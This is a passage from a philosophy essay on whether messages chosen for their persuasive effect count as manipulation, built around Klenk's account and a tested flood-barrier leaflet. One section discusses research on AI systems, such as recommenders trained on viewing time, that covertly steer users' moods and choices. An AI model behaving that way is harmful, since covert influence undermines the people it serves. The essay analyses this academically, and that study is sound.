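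Klenk noticed that the switching condition was not enough. He imagines an influencer who can reach Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so on the switching condition alone nobody could manipulate him with a proof. Klenk thinks that is wrong, because people can use good methods for bad purposes, so he adds the revealing condition. But as he words it, the influencer meets that condition too, because any proof the influencer might have chosen would have revealed reasons to Spock.

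The revealing condition is the contrapositive of the switching condition. "If it had not revealed reasons, he would not have chosen it" becomes "if he had chosen it, it would have revealed reasons". A plain if-then statement is always true or false together with its contrapositive, but a statement about what would have happened sometimes isn't. For example, it may be true that if it had rained yesterday, it would not have rained hard, but it cannot be true that if it had rained hard, it would not have rained. So the revealing condition could add something in principle, but it adds nothing in Spock's case, because every available method reveals reasons to him.

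The honest engineer in the last row has misread a table of flood levels, so her leaflet gives voters no real reason for the barrier. She would have changed it if she had noticed, but she did not, so she used a leaflet that reveals no reasons and fails both conditions. Yet she is obviously not a manipulator. We could repair this by asking what she would have done if she had believed that her leaflet revealed no reasons. But that repair does not help with Spock, because a sender who believed that a proof would leave him unmoved would drop it too.

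A more promising approach is to imagine a different hearer. If Spock had been open to flattery, an influencer who wanted him to understand would still have sent him proofs, while one who only wanted results might not have. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, similarly imagines a trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, and changes his tactics accordingly. Klenk thinks the trickster would still be acting manipulatively. But what a person would do with another audience does not always show what she is doing with this one. A teacher may be explaining a proof because she wants her class to understand it, even though she would bribe a class that refused to listen.

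### Why the sender did it

Elsewhere Klenk states the idea in terms of the sender's actual reasons. In the 2021 article, a manipulator is someone who tries to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals any reasons that person may have for it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes manipulation as influence directed at some result, where the choice of means is "not explained by the aim to reveal reasons". By then he had replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about revealing reasons. He compares them with Harry Frankfurt's bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. A manipulator's reasons can still turn out to be good, just as bullshit can turn out to be true.

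At first this wording seems to avoid the difficulties with the two conditions. A campaign that picks its leaflet by counting votes aims to win. In a town where only reasons move people, the leaflet wins because it reveals reasons, but nobody picked it with the aim of revealing them. The engineer who misread her table did have that aim, although she failed. So by this wording the campaign acts manipulatively in both towns, and she does not. This result depends on the word "aim". In 2021 Klenk also wrote that an influence is not manipulative as long as somebody chose it because it reveals reasons. On one natural reading, that would clear the campaign in the town where only reasons move people.

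A harder case is a campaign that learns its voters respond only to reasons, and so tells its writers to make the reasons as clear as possible. The writers aim to reveal reasons, and this aim explains the leaflet, but they have it only because it wins votes. If having this aim clears them of manipulation, it also clears a politician who argues well for environmental protection just to get elected, and Klenk counts her as a manipulator. His manuscript has a stricter standard, on which a manipulator never reveals reasons "as a final end", meaning for its own sake. This gives the verdict he wants on the politician, but it is harsh on some honest businesses. A shop may train its assistants to explain every product properly because customers who understand what they are buying return fewer goods. The shop does this for money, but it would be strange to call the explanations manipulative.

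Perhaps the difference is that the shop's assistants stick to its policy of explaining the product even when flattery would win a customer over more easily, whereas the politician would change her approach as soon as something else worked better. This seems the best way to separate them. But it is again a claim about what people would have done, so the later wording does not entirely free the account from such claims.

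Klenk writes in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the aim of revealing reasons must play "a decisive role" in the choice, but motives can be mixed. Suppose the campaign excluded unsound leaflets because it did not want to mislead anybody. Its concern for the voters' reasons then explains why it printed a sound leaflet, while the vote count explains why it printed this sound leaflet rather than one of the other 199. Whether the concern for reasons was decisive depends on which choice we are explaining. This question does not arise if the campaign checked its facts only because its lawyers insisted, since no part of the process was then for the voters' sake.

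Motives are also difficult to observe. Klenk suggests comparing a message with the one the sender would have written if they had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. For the two leaflets there may be no difference, since the engineer had that aim and wrote the same words as the campaign. The comparison should work better over a long series of leaflets, because a campaign that selects by votes will probably eventually print something the engineer would not have written.

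In 2021 Klenk proposed a simpler question about Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. He asked whether the designers would have chosen these messages if the messages had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He says the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no", but he presumably means "yes", because designers who would have dropped the messages for failing to reveal reasons cared about revealing them.

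### Does the view condemn too much?

Klenk raises the objection that his view makes manipulation too common. It counts very many economic exchanges as manipulative, because the seller does not aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. Much the same is true of a defence lawyer who picks, from several sound arguments, the ones jurors tend to like, and who would gladly use anything else that moved them if the judge allowed it. Klenk also accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that involves force. This is awkward, since most people introduce manipulation by contrasting it with coercion.

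Teachers are easier to defend. A teacher who tries one explanation after another until something works is selecting for effect, but the effect she wants is that her pupils see why the answer is right, so the aim to reveal reasons explains her choice. That aim would not explain her choice if she cared only about exam results and switched to a jingle that let her pupils produce the answer without understanding it. On Klenk's view, whether a message is manipulative depends on which effect the sender selects for. The flood-barrier campaign could have tested its drafts by asking readers to explain the case for the barrier and printed the draft they understood best, which might have been the same leaflet.

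In his manuscript, Klenk objects to a rival account on which people manipulate whenever they do not care whether the change they want is reasonable for the other person. He argues that it would condemn a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the ends of everyone who walks past. On Klenk's own account, the marketer is innocent if he chose the poster to show people those benefits, but not if he chose it because it sold more than a poster with a smiling model, which would put him in the same position as the campaign.

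One of Klenk's own cases also suggests that the definition is too broad. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. Klenk supposes that there is ample evidence for doing so, but the only information Bart can accept favours Donald Trump. Kelly wins him over by appealing to his belief that anyone associated with donkeys, the emblem of Biden's party, ought to hold office. Klenk uses the case to cast doubt on Noggle's account, and says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. But the appeal to donkeys reveals none of the real reasons for voting for Biden, and Kelly chose it because it would work, so it is manipulative on Klenk's definition. Anyone who shares his doubt about the case has some reason to doubt the definition too.

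Klenk's general answer to the charge is that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong. An influence either is manipulative or is not, but how bad it is depends on the situation. He holds that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that call for persuasion in that situation. Lovers may manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. Parents often manipulate small children, and this becomes less acceptable as the children grow better able to respond to reasons. We can extend this to the defence lawyer. Everybody in the courtroom knows that she is there to win, and the prosecution gets to answer her, whereas a patient does not expect her doctor to be trying to win.

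Gorin cannot give this answer as easily, because he turns his account into a moral principle. In its simplest version, the principle is that it is wrong to intentionally influence anyone by a process that fails to track reasons. He then makes an exception for people who do not respond to reasons, such as a drunk man waving a gun. That exception does not cover an advertiser whose readers are able to weigh the benefits of a medicine.

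Klenk separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. This answers the charge that he condemns too many people, but it also makes his definition less useful. If the lawyer, the shopkeeper and the parent can all act manipulatively without doing wrong, then learning that a leaflet was manipulative tells a voter little about whether to object to it. She also has to know what campaigns owe to voters, which the definition does not cover. Klenk seems to recognize the difficulty when he discusses systems that generate text and images. He worries that his account might make all of them manipulative, which he says would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses. It is hard to see why the same breadth would be harmless when the account is applied to sellers.

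In the 2021 article, Klenk says that his account defines manipulative action but not what it is to be manipulated. So even if he is right about the flood-barrier campaign, his account leaves open whether the voter was manipulated.

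## Selection for effect without an intention

Suppose the flood-barrier campaigners stop choosing leaflets themselves. They give their 200 drafts to a program that sends different drafts to different addresses and counts the pledges of support that come back. It drops the drafts that bring in few pledges and prints more of the ones that bring in many. By polling day most of the town has received the same leaflet. The campaigners wanted votes, but none of them decided to use this leaflet's argument or had any reason to prefer it to the others. Whether the leaflet can still be manipulative on a sender-side account depends on the account's exact criteria.

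### Motive, disposition and history

A sender's motive is what she hopes to achieve by sending a message. Her disposition is what she would have sent in other circumstances, for instance if she had found her argument weak. The history is the process that led to this message rather than another. The engineer who writes her own leaflet wants voters to see a good reason, would rewrite the leaflet if the reason turned out to be bad, and chose her argument because she thought it was the best. It makes no difference which of the three we ask about in her case.

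It does make a difference with a retired teacher who volunteers for the campaign. She reads the winning leaflet, finds its argument convincing and delivers it along her street because she wants her neighbours to understand it. She would throw the bundle away if someone showed her a mistake in it. Her motive and disposition are like the engineer's, but her leaflet is the one that won the most votes in a test.

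A local councillor, by contrast, wants the barrier because his brother-in-law will build it, and he would use any argument that worked. But he is lazy, so he prints the first one he thinks of and never compares it with another. His motive is worse than the volunteer's and he is willing to switch arguments, yet no process has selected his leaflet for its effect.

Disposition can also differ from both motive and history. Another engineer might write a leaflet only to explain the barrier. She panics easily, and a bad poll in the last week would have led her to send out a photograph of a drowned dog instead. The poll is good, so the idea never occurs to her. A test based on what senders would have done may count this against her, depending on which circumstances we consider, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong so far.

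The volunteer's case also shows that we need to say whose choice we are judging. Klenk asks whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of means. That aim explains why the volunteer delivered the leaflet, but not why the leaflet contains this argument rather than one of the other 199. It would be unfair to call her a manipulator, but if we looked only at her choice, we would miss the process that selected the argument.

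### How a history gives a message a function

Philosophers of biology can describe such a process without mentioning anyone's aims. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the etiological view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this with windshield wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer wanted something to clear the water. Hearts are there because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood, which required no intention.

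Larry Wright gave this idea its best-known form in a 1973 article. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), the article decisively changed the direction of the debate. In Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation that covers cultural practices as well as biological traits, explains that selection from a variety of options can meet the first condition. The program's leaflet meets it because the leaflet is still in circulation as a result of changing votes when other drafts did not. It meets the second condition because circulating it changes votes.

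The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a stricter version. Roughly, an item has the function of producing an effect if it is copied from earlier items and exists partly because they had that effect. The leaflets that the program prints on Tuesday are copies of Monday's, and they exist because Monday's brought in pledges. Neither Monday's leaflets nor the engineer's had such predecessors, although on Wright's broader formula the engineer's leaflet can have the function of explaining the barrier, because she wrote it for that purpose.

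Two leaflets with the same words can therefore have different functions. A sender-side account of the program's leaflet needs a difference like this, since it cannot appeal to an intention to use that argument. But having the function of affecting people is not enough for manipulation. A manufacturer might test several smoke alarm sounds and keep the one that woke the most sleepers. That sound has the function of changing what people do, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative.

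### Signals that nobody intended

Biologists sometimes use "manipulation" for influence of this kind. From the late 1970s, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that many animal signals are better understood as ways of getting another animal to do something than as ways of informing it. For example, a male cricket's song gets a female to walk to his burrow, so he does not have to drag her there. Manipulation in this sense requires little more than selection for effect, and the female may be better or worse off for coming.

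Krebs and Dawkins also pointed out that receivers evolve. If responding to a signal harms them, natural selection favours those that resist it, and signallers may then need louder or more repetitive signals. If both sides gain from the response, a quiet signal that takes little energy can be enough.

Deception is a useful comparison because it requires something to go wrong on the receiver's side. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, want an account that covers both human liars and fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females, then eat the males that come. They presumably don't intend to cause false beliefs. An account that leaves out intention, however, needs another way to distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

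The usual solution in biology is to require that the signal misinforms, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Brian Skyrms made the first part precise. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)],

which measures how far the message changes the probability of that state. A message misinforms if it raises the probability of something that is not so, or lowers the probability of something that is. Suppose that one dark patch in five contains a *Photinus* female, but that four in five of the patches with the right flash do. The flash then carries log₂ (0.8/0.2) = 2 bits in favour of a female being there. When the flash comes from a *Photuris*, those two bits are misinformation.

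Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirements that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the deceived, because people tell white lies that help the person they deceive, and some do so to their own disadvantage. They define deception by its function instead. A state is deceptive if it actually misinforms and has the etiological function of causing misinformation or of keeping some piece of information from the receiver. Natural selection can supply this function, but so can a speaker's intention, so the definition also covers ordinary liars.

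They test the definition on capuchin monkeys. A monkey that mistakenly thinks a predator is near gives an alarm call and misinforms the others. It does not deceive them, since alarm calls exist in the population largely because they have carried accurate information. Low-ranking capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and lets the callers get at the food. This practice is deceptive if it persists because it misleads, or if the caller means to mislead.

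A mutation might suddenly make many animals misuse a call. Artiga and Paternotte would regard this as a kind of collective error at first, since the misuse did not spread because of its effect. Similarly, if the program varied the leaflets' wording at random and added a misleading phrase, the phrase would have no function at first. It could acquire one once the program kept it because it misled people. This could happen quickly, since Artiga and Paternotte accept Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that functions depend on a trait's recent history.

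The definition can apply to a leaflet in which everything is true. Suppose voters wrongly conclude from the winning leaflet that its author thought the reason it gives was the best one for the barrier. If drafts that gave this impression won more pledges because of it, then misinforming voters about the source became part of the winning leaflet's function, and the leaflet is deceptive. If the impression made no difference to the pledges, it is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart.

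We cannot simply turn this into a definition of manipulation. The preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) says that its author originally planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but changed his mind partly because of work by Artiga and Paternotte. A definition would also have to specify which effect a manipulative message has the function of producing. For deception, the obvious effect is misinforming, but there is no agreed counterpart for manipulation. If the effect is changing votes, every leaflet that wins a test will qualify. If it is making voters reason badly, the definition depends on a receiver-side standard, and we still have to say what bad reasoning is.

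### Machines that select for effect

Where there is no intention to manipulate, Klenk appeals to the absence of a function. He discusses software that tests versions of a website on visitors and automatically installs the winner. The owner may only want more sales, but the winning version may contain a trick he never asked for. Klenk thinks the owner can be said to act manipulatively because he did not care how the site influenced people. The influence was no accident, since the owner aimed at sales, although he did not intend the means.

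Klenk extends the view to systems themselves. He interprets the requirement of an aim in terms of function, so an animal, an automated system or even a simple artefact can have a goal. A button that invites a viewer to watch another video may have the function of keeping her on the site. The influence is manipulative if the means it uses does not have the function of revealing reasons. Klenk's example is a subscription that is easy to start and very tedious to cancel. The design exists because it keeps customers paying, which can be true even if no individual or group intended that result.

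In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also try to define manipulation without requiring that a designer intend it. In one of their examples, a video service trains its recommender, the program that chooses what to show next, to maximize viewing time. The recommender might steer a viewer towards a ten-part series that she feels compelled to finish only because she has started it. The paper defines a system as manipulative if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change people, and doing so intentionally and covertly. Here "intentionally" means that we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, which the paper says implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

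Roughly, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity the system is trained to maximize. If a path leads from the decisions to that quantity through a viewer's mood, the system has an incentive to control her mood. It may not act on this incentive, since a partly trained system may not have learned how to.

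Carroll and colleagues also argue that a system can be manipulative without having any incentive. A recommender with random initial settings and no training could, by luck, covertly influence its users in many different situations, always in ways that keep them watching. Training has given it no objective, but it behaves as though it had one. They count it as manipulative because they judge a system by its disposition, whatever its history. On the etiological view, by contrast, keeping people watching is not this recommender's function, however reliably it does so, because it was not retained for that effect.

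This makes their definition useful when we know nothing about how a system was built, but it also creates a difficulty, which they acknowledge. Any behaviour fits some objective, because we can always invent one that scores 1 for doing exactly what the system did and 0 for anything else. They suggest counting only objectives that are shorter to state than a full description of the behaviour. A table of fixed responses that covertly influences everyone in many settings would probably count as manipulative, but one that influences a single person in one setting and otherwise responds at random probably would not. The objective would have to single out that setting, so it would be about as complicated as the behaviour itself.

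The problem is less serious when we know how the system was trained. If a programmer trained the recommender on viewing time, we don't have to guess which objective to consider. Carroll and colleagues say that a system with a clear incentive from training is easier to assess than one that only behaves as if it had one.

Their definition requires covertness but not harm. Without the covertness requirement, it would include a program that chooses mathematics exercises to improve its pupils' understanding, since such a program has to change their beliefs to be useful. They define covertness as a matter of degree, which depends on how aware people are of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. It is unclear how covert this makes the barrier leaflet, because a voter knows that it is meant to win her vote but not that it beat 199 others or which of its features made the difference.

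### What a test selects for

We can't infer how a leaflet wins votes from its function of winning them or from an incentive to win them. To ask clearly how it does so, we need a distinction from Sober's earlier work, which he restates in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it do better on average than those without it, but selection *for* the trait only when having it causes them to do better.

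One of his examples is a batch of marbles that someone sorts through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. This is selection of red marbles, but selection for roundness, because a round green marble would also have gone through.

Suppose a new pool of 100 drafts contains 50 sound ones and 50 unsound ones, and 20 percent of the sound drafts and 10 percent of the unsound ones pass a test of persuasion. Then 10 sound drafts and 5 unsound ones survive, so two thirds of the survivors are sound. If the audience's responses reverse those rates, 5 sound drafts and 10 unsound ones survive, and only one third are sound. In both cases the campaign kept whatever persuaded people, regardless of whether it was sound.

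The test multiplies the odds that a draft is sound by the ratio of the pass rate for sound drafts to the pass rate for unsound ones. In the first case the odds go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. A second test on new readers, with the same pass rates, would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The result also depends on how many drafts were sound to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 had been sound, the first audience would have passed 2 sound drafts and 9 unsound ones. More than four fifths of the survivors would have been unsound, even though these readers favour sound arguments.

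Sober makes a similar point about evolution. Jerry Fodor argued that there can be no laws about which traits natural selection favours, since being large is no better in general than being small. Sober replies that such a law has to specify the environment. Readers are the most important part of a leaflet's environment, so whether soundness helps it depends largely on them.

Even the favourable result, however, shows only that there was selection of sound drafts. It does not show that soundness persuaded anyone. Suppose that the sound drafts happen to be shorter on the whole, and that readers respond only to length:

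| Drafts | Number in the pool | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and short | 40 | 10 |
| Sound and long | 10 | 0 |
| Unsound and short | 20 | 5 |
| Unsound and long | 30 | 0 |

A quarter of the short drafts pass, whether sound or not, and none of the long ones do. Overall, 20 percent of the sound drafts and 10 percent of the unsound ones still pass, and two thirds of the survivors are sound. But the test has selected for shortness. Sound drafts pass more often only because they are more often short, so their soundness is incidental, as redness was with the marbles. To find out whether soundness matters to readers, the campaign would have to compare sound and unsound drafts of the same length, and preferably alike in every other way too.

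If readers check the figures and follow the inferences, a draft can do better because it is sound. Selecting drafts for their effect then indirectly selects for soundness, even though nobody on the campaign cares about it.

A town where only reasons move people is a problem for the functional version of Klenk's view. There, a leaflet wins votes by revealing reasons, and the program keeps it because it wins votes. Both effects help explain why the leaflet is still in print, so on the etiological view revealing reasons seems to be one of its functions. The leaflet would then not be manipulative, even though the campaigners are still indifferent to whether it reveals reasons. Klenk could reply that its only function is to win pledges, because the program counts nothing else. But natural selection preserves hearts only because they aid survival and reproduction, and we still say that the function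 of the heart is to pump blood.

The campaign's original 200 drafts were all sound, so every possible winner was sound too. But the test could not have selected for soundness. On Sober's definition, selection for a trait requires an alternative to it in the population, and no draft was unsound. The winner won because of some other difference, perhaps a reason that was easier to understand or a more frightening photograph.

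## Sound arguments chosen because they work

If the winning draft won because its reason was easier to understand, a voter who reads it follows a sound argument, even though the campaign chose that argument to win votes. Gorin and Klenk both hold that a sender can manipulate people using only good reasons, and that any account requiring a fault in the hearer's reasoning is therefore mistaken.

### The identical-message argument

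We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Two senders can send the same words to two hearers who are alike in mood, beliefs and circumstances, and the hearers will then reason in the same way.
2. A purely receiver-side account judges a case only by how the hearer reasons, so it has to judge these two cases alike.
3. The two messages can still have different selection histories.
4. In at least one such pair, one case is manipulation and the other is not.

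An account of manipulation that considers only how a message works on the hearer is therefore incomplete. The difference between the cases could come from how the messages were chosen.

The nurse and Dr. Rasmussin already make such a pair, and most receiver-side theorists allow for it by adding a condition on the sender's intentions. That repair works only because both patients reasoned badly. An extra condition can only narrow what counts as manipulation. If both hearers in a pair reason well and one is still manipulated, an account that requires bad reasoning will miss this case, whatever conditions it adds on the sender. Gorin needs a pair of this kind because he wants to show that manipulation does not always bypass or subvert the hearer's rational capacities.

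One could resist the argument at an earlier step by holding that the quality of reasoning depends on its connection with the facts. A woman who reads the correct time from a stopped clock goes through the same steps as a woman whose clock works, but we might say that only the second is finding out the time. Similarly, one could say that the voter with the campaign's leaflet reasons worse than the voter with the engineer's. But this account would no longer be purely receiver-side, because one would have to know where each leaflet came from before judging the reasoning.

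### What else is going on in the cases

The most striking of the cases meant to supply the pair is Gorin's Lucrative Suicide. James argues his cousin Jacques out of believing in God so that Jacques will kill himself and James will inherit his money. An honest atheist would presumably also have presented the strongest arguments, so James's choice of arguments is not odd. But he chose the subject because he wanted the discussion to lead to his cousin's death.

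Suppose instead that Jacques is about to give his savings to a fraudulent preacher, and James, who gains nothing either way, presents the same arguments to stop him. James still chose the arguments for their effect on what Jacques will do. Some people might call this manipulation, particularly if James pretends that he just enjoys philosophy, but it is a much weaker case of it. Or suppose that James does want the money and says so before he begins. That would be monstrous, and perhaps incitement to suicide, but "manipulation" no longer seems the right word. The death and the concealed motive seem to explain most of why the original case looked like manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, accepts that James manipulates Jacques and attributes this to James's ulterior motive.

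In Gorin's Trust Me, a man spends two months winning a woman's trust so that he can lie to her later. He then has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she read the man's journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her. Gorin also thinks she had good reason to trust him during those months, because the lie that would have been a reason not to trust him was never going to happen.

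His departure saved her from the lie, but she still falsely believed that he was honest, and he had gone to great trouble to make her believe it. Her beliefs about the subjects of his advice are sounder, and it is less obvious that he manipulated her into those. Without the planned lie, there would be very little reason to call his conduct manipulative. A doctor new to a village may take special care over her advice because she wants her patients to trust her, and nobody would call that manipulation if she also meant to deserve their trust.

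In Gorin's case Global Warming, the candidate Green cares only about the climate. She asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters and takes the positions that will win, so she chooses her positions for their effect in almost the same way as the flood-barrier campaign. Gorin stipulates that these positions are also correct.

But a vote for Green is also a vote for someone who will pursue climate policies that most of her supporters oppose. A good reason for a policy isn't always a good reason to vote for a candidate who adopts it, and her voters did not know what mattered most to her. Gorin could stipulate that her climate policies are correct too, but her voters would still have misunderstood what they were voting for. If Green had said at every rally that the climate was her only real concern, and that she had taken the rest of her programme from the polls, people who voted for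 her anyway would have made a bargain with her, as parties do with each other whenever they form a coalition.

In Klenk's Hijacking reason, a politician finds that voters care a great deal about the environment. She does not care about it at all, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. The example need not involve any surprise after the election. Klenk contrasts her with a politician who thinks voters are irrational and makes sexist remarks to provoke the opposition into a reaction that will help him. The first politician offers reasons because she thinks her voters will respond to them.

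Much depends on what she will do in office. Klenk first describes her as indifferent, but he later mentions her "true disgust for environmental policies", which would be a good reason to doubt that she will carry them out. If she is only indifferent, she may keep every promise for as long as voters care about it. They will then get what they voted for, and they will have voted for it for the good reasons she gave. The only remaining objection is that she let them think she shared their concern. A government lawyer may argue just as well in court for a river pollution rule he doesn't care about. Nobody feels manipulated by him, because nobody takes his arguments as a sign of what he cares about.

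Cohen describes a case in which every argument is sincere. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D rather than option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, and finally D, giving her good reasons each time. Gabby never learns of the plan. Cohen thinks that Daphne manipulated her, although Gabby reasoned properly at every step and had nothing against D in the first place. However, Daphne does conceal her aim, and the arguments may not fully explain Gabby's choice of D, since she finds the last move natural partly because she has got used to C.

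A concealed aim can't be the whole explanation, because people often give good advice for private reasons without manipulating anyone. Cohen compares two cases in which David truthfully tells Dina that people who could help her career will be at a party. In both, David hopes she will bring a friend he finds attractive. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked David whether she should go, but does if David approached her unasked, knowing that she was interested in him. Cohen concludes that we need a practical sense of which motives matter, and that no definition will give us one.

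But Cohen has changed two things at once. If Dina is interested in David, she may mistake what he says for an invitation and go to the party because of it. David can foresee this, so a receiver-side theorist can explain the verdict by the mistake he encourages. If David had simply raised the subject with a Dina who had no interest in him, most people would probably think him no worse than a little calculating.

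### A leaflet with nothing to hide

To find out whether selection for effect is enough to make a message manipulative, we need a case without these extra features. Suppose the flood-barrier campaigners live in the town and want the barrier because their streets flood. Each of their 200 drafts gives a sound argument, states the cost of the barrier and deals fairly with the strongest objection. They print the draft that changes the most votes, with a note on the front explaining how they chose it and where to read the other 199. A voter reads the leaflet, checks a figure or two, and votes for the barrier because of its argument.

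| Account | Manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass or Subvert View | No | The voter's rational capacities work properly |
| Susser and colleagues | No | The influence is open and exploits no weakness |
| Hanna | No | Her deliberation does not get worse |
| Renzo | No | Nobody tries to make her fall short of her reasons |
| Noggle in 1996 | No | The campaigners are not trying to produce a state they regard as faulty |
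| Noggle in 2025 | No | She makes no mistake |
| Gorin | Probably not | The campaigners share the voters' reasons for wanting the barrier |
| Klenk | Yes | The vote count explains the choice of this leaflet |
| Cohen | At most slightly | The leaflet has few of the features he associates with manipulation |

The entry for Gorin uses a definition from another of Gorin's papers, as quoted by Cohen. Two of its four conditions cover senders who see no good reason for the act or are not moved by that reason, and neither fits these campaigners. The other two cover a sender who is moved by the hearer's reason but leads the hearer to act for a different reason, and a sender who uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

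The campaigners want the barrier because of the floods, which are also a good reason for the voters to want it. They might still meet the condition about "some other reason" if the winning leaflet was about insurance premiums, which they had never considered, though that seems harsh. Whether they meet the condition about means depends on whether their means is the argument, which bears on the decision, or the test that picked it, which might have picked anything. Cohen thinks this condition is much too broad anyway, since it would count someone who encourages a colleague with a pat on the shoulder as a manipulator.

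Cohen denies that manipulation has a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that calling an influence manipulation compares it to operating a mechanism, and that the comparison can fit more or less well. It fits better if the influencer gets inside the other person's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, hides what he is doing, affects her in ways she does not want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. The campaigners found out what moves their readers, which is a little like looking for the right button. But they did it openly, they exploited no vulnerability, and people expect campaigns to try to win votes.

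Klenk's 2021 article holds that manipulation is sometimes overt, so on his view the note changes nothing. He may be right, and the campaigners may only have been open about manipulating the voter. But it is hard to see what she could complain about, since they told her what they did, she could have read the other drafts, and she voted for a good reason. We can still criticize the campaigners' priorities, because they would have printed a weaker argument if it had done better in the test, but the note lets her take those priorities into account.

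Such a note would not clear every message of manipulation, since pressure can work even when it is open, as it did on Janice. Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* adds the case of a couple who have agreed to decide about holidays between themselves, until one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping. If the campaign had printed a photograph and announced that it made readers feel too guilty to vote no, the announcement would have done little to clear it. The tested leaflet fares better because it still offers a sound argument once everything is disclosed.

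Disclosure creates a difficulty for the identical-message argument. If the engineer's leaflet matches the campaign's word for word, it must carry the same note, which would be false in her case. If she leaves the note out, the messages differ, and so do the hearers, because only the campaign's hearer knows about a test. We can avoid this by using a note that is true of both leaflets. It could tell readers that some leaflets in this referendum contain their authors' best arguments, that others did best in a test on voters, and that the sender will not reveal which kind this one is.

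A voter who reads that note need not have any false belief about how the leaflet was chosen. Suppose she receives the engineer's leaflet and her neighbour receives the campaign's. Both reason well and in the same way, although their leaflets were chosen differently. The argument needs this pair of cases, and it is very hard to believe that only the neighbour has been manipulated. Klenk's account may imply that the campaign acted manipulatively, but then we would be using the account to judge the case, when the cases were supposed to support the account.

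### Bad faith without manipulation

Receiver-side theorists still have to explain why it seems natural to call James and Green, in Gorin's cases, manipulators. They could say that the two men are guilty of insincerity or bad faith, which is a different fault. Some insincere acts are certainly not manipulative. In one of Cohen's examples, a passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says he has no idea, because he woke up in a bad mood and wants to avoid a conversation. He deceives the passer-by but hardly manipulates him.

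This does not show that Green is only insincere. Smith just wanted to be left alone, whereas Green wanted something from her voters and used insincerity to get it. Nathaniel Klemp, a writer on manipulative rhetoric whom Cohen's 2023 paper quotes, thinks all manipulation involves some insincerity. If he is right, calling Green insincere does not rule out that she manipulated her voters.

Cohen also offers cases in which the speaker means what he says. In one, someone needs help from a colleague with a weakness for flattery, so he praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he really admires. In another, Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job in a poor market and take a master's degree. He gives this advice because it is excellent, and he plans to follow it himself. But Rachel feels compelled to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks without enthusiasm to keep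 her from guessing his plans. Cohen counts both the praise and Michael's unenthusiastic delivery as manipulative.

The praise works because the colleague goes out of her way for anyone who flatters her, so a receiver-side account can explain what is wrong with it. Michael's case is harder, because his trick helps Rachel act on good reasons she would otherwise have rejected. If he manipulates her, manipulation does not require making someone reason worse. But Cohen's verdict concerns how Michael hides his plans, which many people would call tact. The verdict gives little support to the idea that good advice can be manipulative just because someone chose it for its effect.

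### A false belief about the sender

Another reply is that the hearer does go wrong, because she has a false belief about why the sender is talking to her. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, defends Noggle's 1996 account against Gorin and argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. A false belief falls short of the ideal for beliefs, so if Green deliberately gives voters the impression that she is running for the sake of the popular policies, she leads them astray in Noggle's sense.

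Noggle (2025) and Renzo can use the same idea. Green's voters make a mistake about her priorities, and she intentionally keeps them from weighing something that matters to their choice. Both can therefore agree with Gorin that she manipulates the voters, while denying that they were responding properly to their reasons.

Klenk objects that this reply comes close to a vicious circle. The voters in Hijacking reason thought sensibly about the environment, so he asks which norm they could have violated. He suggests it would have to be something like a rule against acting on disingenuous influences. Manipulation would then be an attempt to make someone break a rule against being manipulated, and we would need to know what manipulation is before we could apply the definition. Klenk also finds it implausible to judge voters by norms that assume they have full information. He concludes that the relevant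 norm must be one the politician violates.

The circularity depends on how we word the norm. If the norm is only that people's beliefs about a speaker's motives should be true, it doesn't mention manipulation or disingenuousness, so there is no circle. It also doesn't imply that the voters did anything wrong. The traveller whom a stranger sends to the wrong platform has done nothing wrong, but her belief still falls short of the ideal because it is false.

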